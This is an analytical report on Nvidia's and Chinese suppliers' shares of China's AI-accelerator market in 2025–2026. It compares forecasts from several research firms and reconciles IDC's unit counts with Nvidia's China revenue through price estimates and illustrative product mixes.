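Journalists most often repeat the investment bank Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% in 2026, which appeared in TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take 90% of their home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), from the Taiwanese publisher DIGITIMES,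 gives a forecast for high-end chips only. DIGITIMES reporter Li (2026) wrote in July that Chinese chips had passed half the market, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* summarizes executives' answers to Bloomberg's questions about their budgets.

| Estimate | Figure | What it measures | Period |
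|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nvidia 34% | Units, all data-center accelerators | January–June 2026 |
| IDC | Nvidia 55%, Chinese suppliers 41% | Units, all accelerator cards | 2025 |
| Bernstein, in TMTPost | Nvidia about 54% | AI chips | 2025 |
| Bernstein, in ABC News | Nvidia about 40%, Huawei about the same | AI chips | 2025 |
| Bernstein, in both | Nvidia about 8%, Huawei about 50% | AI chips | 2026 (forecast) |
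| DIGITIMES | 2.123 million Chinese chips | Units, high-end cloud accelerators | 2026 (forecast) |
| Li | Chinese suppliers over 50% | AI chips | Mid-2026 |
| TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese suppliers 90% | Probably high-end chips | Forecast reported in August 2026 |
| Morgan Stanley, in 东方财富网 | Chinese suppliers 35%, 45%, 68%, 77%, 95% | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2030 (forecast from 2026) |
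| Bloomberg, in TrendForce | Chinese chips 30%, rising to 46% | Companies' accelerator budgets | 2026 and the following 12 months |

### Where the estimates conflict

Li's figure of more than half is compatible with IDC's count, in which Chinese suppliers shipped somewhat over 60% of the units in the first half of 2026. According to Li's headline, Nvidia leads in training the most advanced models, so Chinese chips may be the majority without handling most of the most demanding work.

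The high-end forecasts leave out a large part of IDC's market. DIGITIMES expects 2.123 million high-end Chinese chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese accelerators that year. If both figures are right, only about 55% of IDC's Chinese accelerators were high-end by DIGITIMES's standard. That standard would presumably also exclude Nvidia's cheaper cards, which could put Nvidia's share far below 34%.

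TrendForce's forecast of a 90% domestic share makes sense only under a narrow definition of this kind. IDC expects about 4.76 million accelerators of all types to ship in China in 2026, so a 90% domestic share would leave about 476,000 for all foreign suppliers. By IDC's count, Nvidia alone had passed that number by June. But TrendForce's forecast was for China's "high-end AI server market", so it could be right even if Nvidia ships many cheap cards.

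Bernstein's 8% forecast also conflicts with IDC's count if it refers to all units. It would mean about 380,000 Nvidia accelerators for the whole year, but IDC counted 678,000 in six months. The forecast could still be right as a share of revenue or of powerful chips. ABC News and TrendForce repeat the figure without saying what it is a share of.

Measuring share by revenue might also explain why Bernstein put Huawei about level with Nvidia in 2025, when IDC had Nvidia shipping 2.7 times as many units. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, or about $9,200 for each of the 812,000 units IDC counted. If Nvidia's average unit was much cheaper, the two companies could have had similar revenue. Using revenue doesn't explain why Bernstein's figure for Nvidia's 2025 share was 54% in one report and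 40% in later ones. The bank may have revised its estimate, or one of the outlets may have misread a chart.

Morgan Stanley's series is harder to compare because it measures self-sufficiency rather than market share. Market share divides shipments of Chinese chips by all shipments, while self-sufficiency normally divides them by demand, including unfilled orders. IDC's 1.65 million Chinese accelerators would be 35% of demand if demand was 4.7 million, compared with the 4 million that suppliers shipped. A shortfall of 700,000 is believable given China's chip shortage, but Morgan Stanley may also have measured demand in money, which would lower the Chinese percentage if Chinese chips were cheaper.

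The bank also forecasts 4.8 million Chinese chips for 2027. At 68% self-sufficiency, that would imply total demand for about 7.1 million chips, about 50% more than IDC expects suppliers to ship in 2026. However, the bank has raised its forecast of the share of demand Chinese suppliers will meet in 2030, from an earlier estimate of 86%, reported in Digital Citizen's *Huawei may take control of China's AI chip market*, to 95% in the October series.

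Bloomberg's 30% is Chinese chips' share of planned spending among the companies it surveyed. It can be lower than the Chinese share of units if the Nvidia hardware those companies buy is more expensive, or if the survey underrepresented large buyers of Chinese chips, such as state-funded data centers.

Forecasts that cover similar things still disagree on two points. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, while DIGITIMES expects 136%. From DIGITIMES's base of 900,000, the difference is up to 480,000 chips. TrendForce and Bernstein also disagree about foreign suppliers. Bernstein gave AMD about 12% in addition to Nvidia's 8%, which leaves at most 80% for Chinese companies. AMD had only 4% of units in IDC's count for 2025, so TrendForce's forecast looks more realistic on this point.

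### Copies and misreadings

Tom's Hardware credits its table of 2025 shipments to TrendForce, but the accompanying text credits the Chinese site Guancha. The table's figures for Nvidia, Huawei, AMD and the larger Chinese suppliers match those in IDC's April report. The table is almost certainly IDC's own count, so it can't be used to confirm IDC's figures.

In October 2026 a story on 凤凰网 similarly presented Bernstein's forecast from December 2025 as current data. It gave Huawei 50% of the market and Nvidia 8%, and attributed the figures to "institutions" and Huawei's annual conference.

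The claim that Huawei will have 60% of the market probably started as a misreading. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* has the 60% share in its headline, but the Financial Times passage it quotes says that Huawei's *sales* will grow by at least 60%, which fits the expected rise in revenue from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) also gives Huawei a projected share of roughly 60%, possibly from the same mistake.

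### Counting only licensed H200s

Counting only Nvidia's licensed H200s would put its share at about 3% at most. Nvidia has not published their number, but Lennart Grunewald estimated about 40,000 for the year to November 2026. If all of them had arrived by June, they would make up 3% of a market that included the other suppliers' 1.33 million units. They could not all have arrived by then, because Nvidia had recorded no revenue from them by mid-May.

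For consistency, the researcher might then drop the weaker Chinese chips too. Compared with only Huawei's 572,000 units, the same 40,000 H200s would be 7%. Both percentages are upper limits, and the true share for the first half was close to zero. Estimates of Nvidia's share for the same six months can therefore range from a third of the market to almost none, even when researchers agree on how many chips arrived.

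### Weighting by processing power

Another approach counts every accelerator but weights each by its computing power. The calculation below uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure from the US export rules, which is about 15,800 for the H200 and 2,370 for the H20. Huawei's 2025 roadmap lists its Ascend 910C at 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 12,800. The 910C represents Huawei's chips in early 2026 better than the newer 950PR does. 虎嗅网 reports that Huawei's Xu Zhijun said in September that not many 950PRs had reached the market yet.

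Huawei's 572,000 units would have a combined TPP of about 7.3 billion if all were 910Cs, while Nvidia's 678,000 would have only 1.6 billion if all were H20s. The whole-market column also includes the other suppliers' 758,000 units, based on a guess that each has half the power of a 910C.

| Assumed mix of Nvidia's 678,000 units | Nvidia's share, compared with Huawei alone | Nvidia's share of the whole market |
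|---|---|---|
| No weighting, each unit counts as one | 54% | 34% |
| All H20s | 18% | 12% |
| 140,000 H200s, the rest H20s | 32% | 22% |
| All H200s | 59% | 47% |

The H20 stands in for all the weaker cards, since little H20 stock was probably left by 2026. If every Nvidia unit were just under the license threshold of 4,800, Nvidia's share of the whole market would be 21% instead of 12%. The row with 140,000 H200s shows the effect of unlicensed chips, using half of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 and assuming that IDC counted them all. These chips would be a fifth of Nvidia's units but 63% of its processing power. The last row is a limiting case that the export records rule out.

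Huawei's total is uncertain too. A 910C has two processors in one package, and the older 910B has one. If IDC counted the processors separately, or if most of Huawei's shipments were 910Bs, Huawei's total would be about half as large, and Nvidia's share would rise from 12% to 16%.

TPP also measures only peak arithmetic. By this measure, the 910C has about 81% of the power of an H100 or H200, which do arithmetic at the same speed, but Hart estimates its actual performance in running language models at 60–70%. TPP doesn't reflect how well chips work together either, even though Epoch AI describes connecting far more chips into a single high-speed system as a central part of Huawei's plans.

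Memory speed may be a fairer weight for running models. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,200 for the 910C. By this measure, Nvidia would have 60% of the two companies' combined total if its units were all H20s, compared with 18% by processing power. If they were all RTX Pro 6000Ds, which read about 1,400 gigabytes a second, it would have 34%. Buyers who train large models and those who only run them could therefore reasonably disagree about which company supplied more of what China needed.

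### What Huawei and Nvidia claim

Asked about Huawei's share in China and its plans abroad, Xu said that Ascend had probably passed Nvidia, according to the data Huawei could collect. Headlines about his remark were less cautious. 虎嗅网, for example, reported in its headline that Ascend was ahead, without either qualification.

Xu and IDC could both be right. Xu spoke in mid-September, more than two months after IDC's period ended. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Huawei's shipments rose by about 14% while Nvidia's fell by about 31%. If both trends had continued, Huawei would have passed Nvidia by the time he spoke. Huawei's data may also leave out smuggled chips. Without 140,000 smuggled chips, Nvidia's first-half total would be 538,000, below Huawei's 572,000. IDC's ranking of the two companies is therefore less certain than its finding that Nvidia's shipments fell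 steeply.

Huang has given several figures over the years. Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive on November 23, 2026, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

- In May 2025 he said Nvidia had had 95% of the Chinese market four years earlier and had 50% by then, as quoted in Red Hot Cyber's *Nvidia loses 95% of the Chinese AI market!* (2025).
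- By October 2025 the share had gone from 95% to zero, according to Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*.
- He later repeated the zero for AI accelerators in an interview covered in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, adding that US export policy had "largely backfired".

Huang's 50% figure for Nvidia's share is lower than other estimates for the period. IDC's figures imply 64% for the first half of 2025, and Bernstein estimated 66% for 2024. Huang may have been referring to the weeks after the H20 license requirement, when sales had collapsed.

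Huang first gave the figure of zero in the second half of 2025, when H20 sales had almost stopped and H200 sales had not begun. It therefore fits the chips Nvidia was trying to get licensed, and it was accurate to within a percentage point or two for advanced chips sold openly to Chinese data centers. It can't refer to everything IDC counts, because IDC's reports imply that Nvidia shipped almost a million accelerators in China in that half-year. Other Nvidia hardware was still reaching Chinese buyers. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead*, compares the zero with the $3.2 billion that Reuters found in Chinese procurement records, which can include hardware that Nvidia first sold elsewhere.

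Huang's August 2025 estimate of a $50 billion opportunity in China looks high compared with Morgan Stanley's forecast of $67 billion for the whole Chinese market in 2030. With the 50% annual growth he suggested, his figure would pass $67 billion in 2026. IDC's count gives his estimate some support, though. The 4 million accelerators it counted in 2025 would have cost about $37 billion at Huawei's average price of $9,200, and better chips would have sold for more.

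Huawei and Nvidia both benefit when Nvidia's share looks small. Huawei wants customers and programmers to commit to Ascend, and they are more likely to if it already leads the market. Nvidia wants Washington to relax export controls, and a fall from 95% to zero is the strongest evidence it can offer that the controls have failed. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) notes that commentators long attributed Huang's advocacy to self-interest, with billions of dollars at stake. The two companies' agreement that Nvidia has lost the market is therefore weak evidence against IDC's count. Nvidia has to answer to regulators and investors for its revenue figures, so they deserve more trust than Huang's percentages.

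## Units against dollars: which product mixes fit both records

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in the first half of its fiscal 2027 would average about $18,300 per unit if spread across 678,000 accelerators. That is too low if all the units were H200s, but more than enough if they were all workstation and gaming cards. Product prices, worldwide graphics card sales and the much lower China revenue of late 2025 narrow the possible mixes further.

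### What the chips cost

Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Nvidia had priced the H200 at about $27,000 for Chinese customers. In May 2025, Reuters reported that the H20 had sold for $10,000 to $12,000 and that Nvidia planned to charge $6,500 to $8,000 for a cheaper Blackwell card. That card became the RTX Pro 6000D, and by September it cost around 50,000 yuan, or $7,000.

Workstation cards have become much more expensive since then. The full RTX Pro 6000, the stronger card on which the 6000D is based, had a list price of $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, according to Gizchina's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* (2026). By June 2026 the price was 55% higher, as Liu's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250* (2026) also reports. Chinese online sellers were asking $18,400 to $21,800 for the card in October, according to Yicai Global's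 *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The full card exceeds the US performance limits, so the Chinese price probably includes a scarcity premium.

The best guide to the 6000D's price in 2026 is the RTX PRO 5500, which had not launched by October 9 and so came too late for IDC's count. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had already ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The 5500 has 84 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1,395 gigabytes a second. Press reports gave almost the same numbers for the 6000D, so the two cards may be nearly the same hardware under different names. If the 6000D's price rose 55%, as the full card's did, it went from $7,000 to about $10,800.

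| Card | Price | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | about $27,000 | Nvidia's price for China, December 2025 |
| H20 | $10,000–12,000 | China, before the April 2025 license requirement |
| RTX Pro 6000D | about $7,000 | China, September 2025 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | about $11,400 | Chinese orders, October 2026 |
| RTX PRO 5000 (72 GB) | $9,100–11,500 | Chinese online sellers, October 2026 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | $13,250 | Nvidia's list price, June 2026 |
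| RTX Pro 6000 | $18,400–21,800 | Chinese online sellers, October 2026 |
| RTX 5090D V2 (gaming) | about $2,300 | Official Chinese price at launch, August 2025 |

Nvidia receives less than these prices when it sells through distributors, and Chinese retail prices normally include a 13% value-added tax. A reasonable guess at Nvidia's average revenue per RTX Pro card that was legal to sell in China is $8,000 in early 2026, though this could easily be off by $2,000 either way.

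### How many H200s the revenue allows

Licensed H200s brought in less than $890 million in the quarter to July 2026. At $27,000 each, that is at most about 33,000 chips, or 5% of IDC's count. The limit would be about 36,000 chips at $25,000 each and about 30,000 at $30,000.

Some of these chips arrived after IDC's period ended. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from licensed H200s by mid-May. If shipments started on May 18 and ran at an even pace until July 26, about 63% would have shipped by the end of June. That would lower the upper limit to about 21,000 chips, or 3% of IDC's count. The true number may be far smaller, because Nvidia said only that the share was below 1%.

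The same revenue limit applies to any H20s Nvidia shipped to China that quarter. At $10,000 each, Nvidia could have shipped at most 89,000, even if it shipped no H200s.

### Revenue per unit in three half-years

Doubling the first quarter's revenue of $4.55 billion and dividing by 678,000 units gives a tighter limit on the average price, about $13,400. But revenue rose to $7.88 billion in the second quarter, which raises the average for the two quarters to $18,300.

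Neither calculation covers exactly the same months as IDC's January-to-June count. One way to adjust is to count each fiscal quarter's revenue in proportion to the share of its days that fell in those months. With revenue of about $3.0 billion for the quarter that ended in January, this gives $11.0 billion for the half-year, or about $16,200 per unit. These estimates are too high if Nvidia made an unusually large part of its fiscal second-quarter sales in July.

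These averages are too high because Chinese customers also bought Nvidia products that IDC didn't count. But a card that IDC did count could have cost more than the average if Nvidia recorded its sale under another country.

The table makes the simpler calculation for all three half-years, using Nvidia's fiscal halves, which run about four weeks later than IDC's.

| IDC's period | Nvidia units | Revenue from China in the nearest fiscal half | Revenue per unit, at most |
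|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 1,211,000 | $13.64 billion | $11,300 |
| July–December 2025 | 989,000 | $6.03 billion | $6,100 |
| January–June 2026 | 678,000 | $12.43 billion | $18,300 |

The middle row is the most informative, because Nvidia was selling hardly any H20s and no licensed H200s in those months. Chinese customers spent only enough to cover $6,100 per unit, even if they bought nothing else. So most of those units must have been cheap, or Nvidia must have sold them earlier or to companies based outside China.

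Even in the first half of 2025, the H20s that Nvidia sold can explain only part of IDC's count of 1.211 million units. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, which is about 380,000 to 460,000 chips at $10,000 to $12,000 each. Servers built with H20s from the previous quarter would add to that, but several hundred thousand units probably came from other products or channels. IDC was already counting those units before the licensing disputes of 2026.

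The rise to $18,300 in 2026 is harder to explain with accelerators. Revenue from China increased by $6.4 billion from one fiscal half to the next, while units fell by 31%. Licensed H200s account for less than $0.9 billion of the increase. If every unit in the count were an RTX Pro card whose price had risen by $4,000 since late 2025, that would explain another $2.7 billion and still leave almost $3 billion unexplained. Much of the new revenue therefore probably came from products outside IDC's count.

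### Workstation and server cards

RTX Pro cards most plausibly explain a large part of the 678,000 units. They are cheap enough to fit the revenue, Nvidia could ship some of them without a license, and they have enough memory to run large models. A 140-gigabyte model fits on two 6000Ds, which together cost about $14,000 in 2025, or just barely on one H200, which cost $27,000. The H200 would run the model faster, but the 6000Ds offered slightly more memory speed per dollar.

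Reported purchases support this explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* retells a Financial Times report, based on industry insiders, that Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. If they bought them at an even pace, about 500,000 would fall in a half-year, equal to 74% of IDC's count. The comparison is rough because the year may not match IDC's, and IDC may not have counted all the cards as data-center accelerators.

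Orders for the RTX PRO 5500 show that big companies will use workstation cards for AI in huge numbers. Chinese customers had ordered more than six million by October 2026, Reuters reports, although Nvidia said it could make no more than three million worldwide in 2027. Some of these orders are probably inflated, since buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of an order have reason to ask for more. Smaller companies were buying too. Tansun Technology, a financial software company that is expanding into renting out computing power, ordered 20,000 cards, Yicai Global reports.

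The orders also cast doubt on how freely buyers could get the 6000D in early 2026, since they rushed to order a nearly identical card a few months later. Perhaps the Chinese regulator's order against the 6000D was still keeping large companies away from it, and they expected less trouble with a card that Nvidia sold for workstations. In that case, other cards, such as the RTX PRO 5000, may have made up more of the first-half count. Companies also need approval to import Nvidia chips that comply with US rules, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Shipping hundreds of thousands of cards would have required either many approvals or weak enforcement.

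Production is less of an obstacle. In September 2025, Reuters reported a JPMorgan estimate from August that suppliers would make about 1.5 million 6000Ds in the second half of that year. The same story described weak demand from large technology companies, so the actual number may have been much lower. But even half the estimate would have left distributors with plenty of cards to sell to smaller buyers in late 2025 and early 2026. Sales from that stock could explain both IDC's high count for the second half of 2025 and the decline that followed as it ran down.

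Nvidia's worldwide revenue limits this explanation, because it includes every card regardless of where the direct customer is based. Nvidia reports that its Graphics segment, which includes gaming and workstation cards, brought in $14.99 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, $5.10 billion more than a year earlier, when the 6000D was not yet on sale. At $8,000 each, 678,000 RTX Pro cards would have brought in $5.42 billion, more than the segment's entire growth. These cards could make up the whole count only if Nvidia's other graphics sales fell, if distributors were selling old stock, or if Nvidia recorded some of the cards in its other segment.

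A smaller number, such as 300,000 RTX Pro cards, fits more easily. Those sales would come to $2.4 billion, a little under half of the growth. This would still be a very large share for one country, but Nvidia attributed part of its growth outside the data center to Blackwell workstations.

### Gaming cards in servers

Gaming cards fit the revenue even more easily. At $2,300 each, 678,000 of them would have cost less than $1.6 billion. They would also explain the low revenue per unit in late 2025, which is hard to explain with RTX Pro cards alone. Buyers also had a reason to choose them, since Chinese companies told Reuters in September 2025 that the RTX 5090 outperformed the 6000D and cost less than half as much on the grey market.

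The main problem is that IDC's count of 678,000 may omit gaming cards that buyers installed themselves. The million cards in the Financial Times report could therefore include several hundred thousand that IDC missed.

The RTX 5090D V2 is also limited by its 24 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for small models, but a 140-gigabyte model needs six cards, which would have to exchange data over ordinary server connections because they lack Nvidia's fast links. For large models, two 84-gigabyte cards make a simpler system for about the same money at 2025 prices.

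### H20s and other stock sold earlier

If server makers were still delivering H20s they had bought before April 2025, IDC would count those chips in 2026 even though Nvidia had recorded the revenue a year or more earlier. IDC's count would then shrink as the stock ran out, and it did fall in both of the following half-years.

Stockpiled H20s are unlikely to be the main explanation for 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity imply that China bought fewer than about 1.6 million H20s in total before the license requirement. IDC counted 1.667 million Nvidia units in total across the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. H20s could account for all of those units only if China had installed none of the chips it bought in 2024 and early 2025.

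Companies were also short of computing power throughout this period, so they had little reason to leave chips unused. Older stock was probably important in the second half of 2025, but in the first half of 2026 it more likely supplied tens of thousands of H20s than hundreds of thousands. Leftover L20s and 6000Ds could add to that total.

### Sales recorded under other countries

If server makers based outside China supplied much of the market, Nvidia's China revenue would look too low for the number of units, as it does in the second half of 2025.

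This helps reconcile the dollars with the units, but it does not show which chips were in the servers. A foreign company needs the same US license as anyone else to ship an H200 to China, so its lawful sales would consist mostly of the same RTX Pro, gaming and older data-center cards that a Chinese server maker would sell. The limit from worldwide Graphics revenue still applies to those sales.

Unlicensed chips are the exception, because they could add powerful, expensive units to IDC's count without adding any China revenue. But at the median estimate they would make up only about a fifth of that count, and less if IDC missed many of them.

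### Errors in the count

A moderate overcount of Nvidia chips by IDC is quite possible. But even if the count were 20% too high, Nvidia's true total would be about 565,000, and most of those units would still need an explanation.

Licensed H200s and the median estimate of unlicensed chips total about 160,000 units. If these were Nvidia's only shipments, IDC's count would be more than four times too high. That is very unlikely, because the reported purchases of a million gaming and workstation cards suggest a large supply that neither Nvidia's H200 sales nor the smuggling estimates include.

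IDC would overstate shipments to China if it counted every Nvidia card bought by a Chinese server maker, including cards in servers that went abroad. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers doubled between the two fiscal halves, perhaps partly because of such exports. If IDC were counting the exported chips, its Nvidia count should have risen too. It fell by 31%, which suggests that exported chips are not a large part of IDC's total.

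### Three illustrative mixes

The following mixes are illustrations, not estimates. Each adds up to 678,000 units and stays within Nvidia's revenue from China. The assumed revenue to Nvidia is $27,000 per H200, $8,000 per RTX Pro card and $2,500 per gaming card. Older stock brings in no new revenue, and Nvidia records sales of the unlicensed chips under other countries.

| | Mostly RTX Pro cards | RTX Pro and gaming cards | More old stock and unlicensed chips |
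|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| RTX Pro cards | 450,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Gaming cards | 60,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| Older stock (H20, L20 and others) | 70,000 | 18,000 | 168,000 |
| Unlicensed chips | 78,000 | 140,000 | 240,000 |
| **Total units** | **678,000** | **678,000** | **678,000** |
| New revenue, excluding unlicensed chips | $4.3 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
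| Left for other sales to Chinese customers | $6.7 billion | $7.8 billion | $9.0 billion |
| RTX Pro revenue as a share of worldwide Graphics growth | 71% | 39% | 24% |

The amounts left for other sales are based on half-year revenue of $11.0 billion and the assumption that Nvidia sold all the lawful cards directly to Chinese customers. If it sold some of them to Taiwanese or American companies, these amounts would be larger. In all three mixes, most of Nvidia's China revenue comes from something other than the accelerators in IDC's count, so a 44% fall in units is of little use for estimating how that revenue should have changed.

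The second half of 2025 is a stricter test. Without the H200s, each mix can be scaled up to 989,000 units and priced at $7,000 for an RTX Pro card and $2,300 for a gaming card. The mix of mostly RTX Pro cards would cost about $4.9 billion, leaving only $1.1 billion of that period's $6.03 billion for everything else Chinese customers bought. That is implausibly little for half a year of gaming, automotive and networking sales, unless companies based outside China bought many of the cards.

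The mix of RTX Pro and gaming cards would cost about $3.5 billion and leave $2.5 billion, which is tight but possible. The mix with more old stock and unlicensed chips would cost about $1.9 billion and leave $4.1 billion. It passes this test by the widest margin, and a large stock of H20s is also more plausible in late 2025 than six months later. But this mix includes 240,000 unlicensed chips for early 2026, well above the median estimate, and IDC would have had to find nearly all of them.

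The mix of RTX Pro and gaming cards therefore requires the fewest unusual assumptions for the first half of 2026. Its total of 500,000 cards also matches the pace implied by the Financial Times report, though the total was chosen partly to do so. The split between workstation and gaming cards is the least certain part. A split of 350,000 RTX Pro cards and 150,000 gaming cards would keep the same total and raise Nvidia's new revenue by only $0.55 billion, too little to show up in its figures for China.
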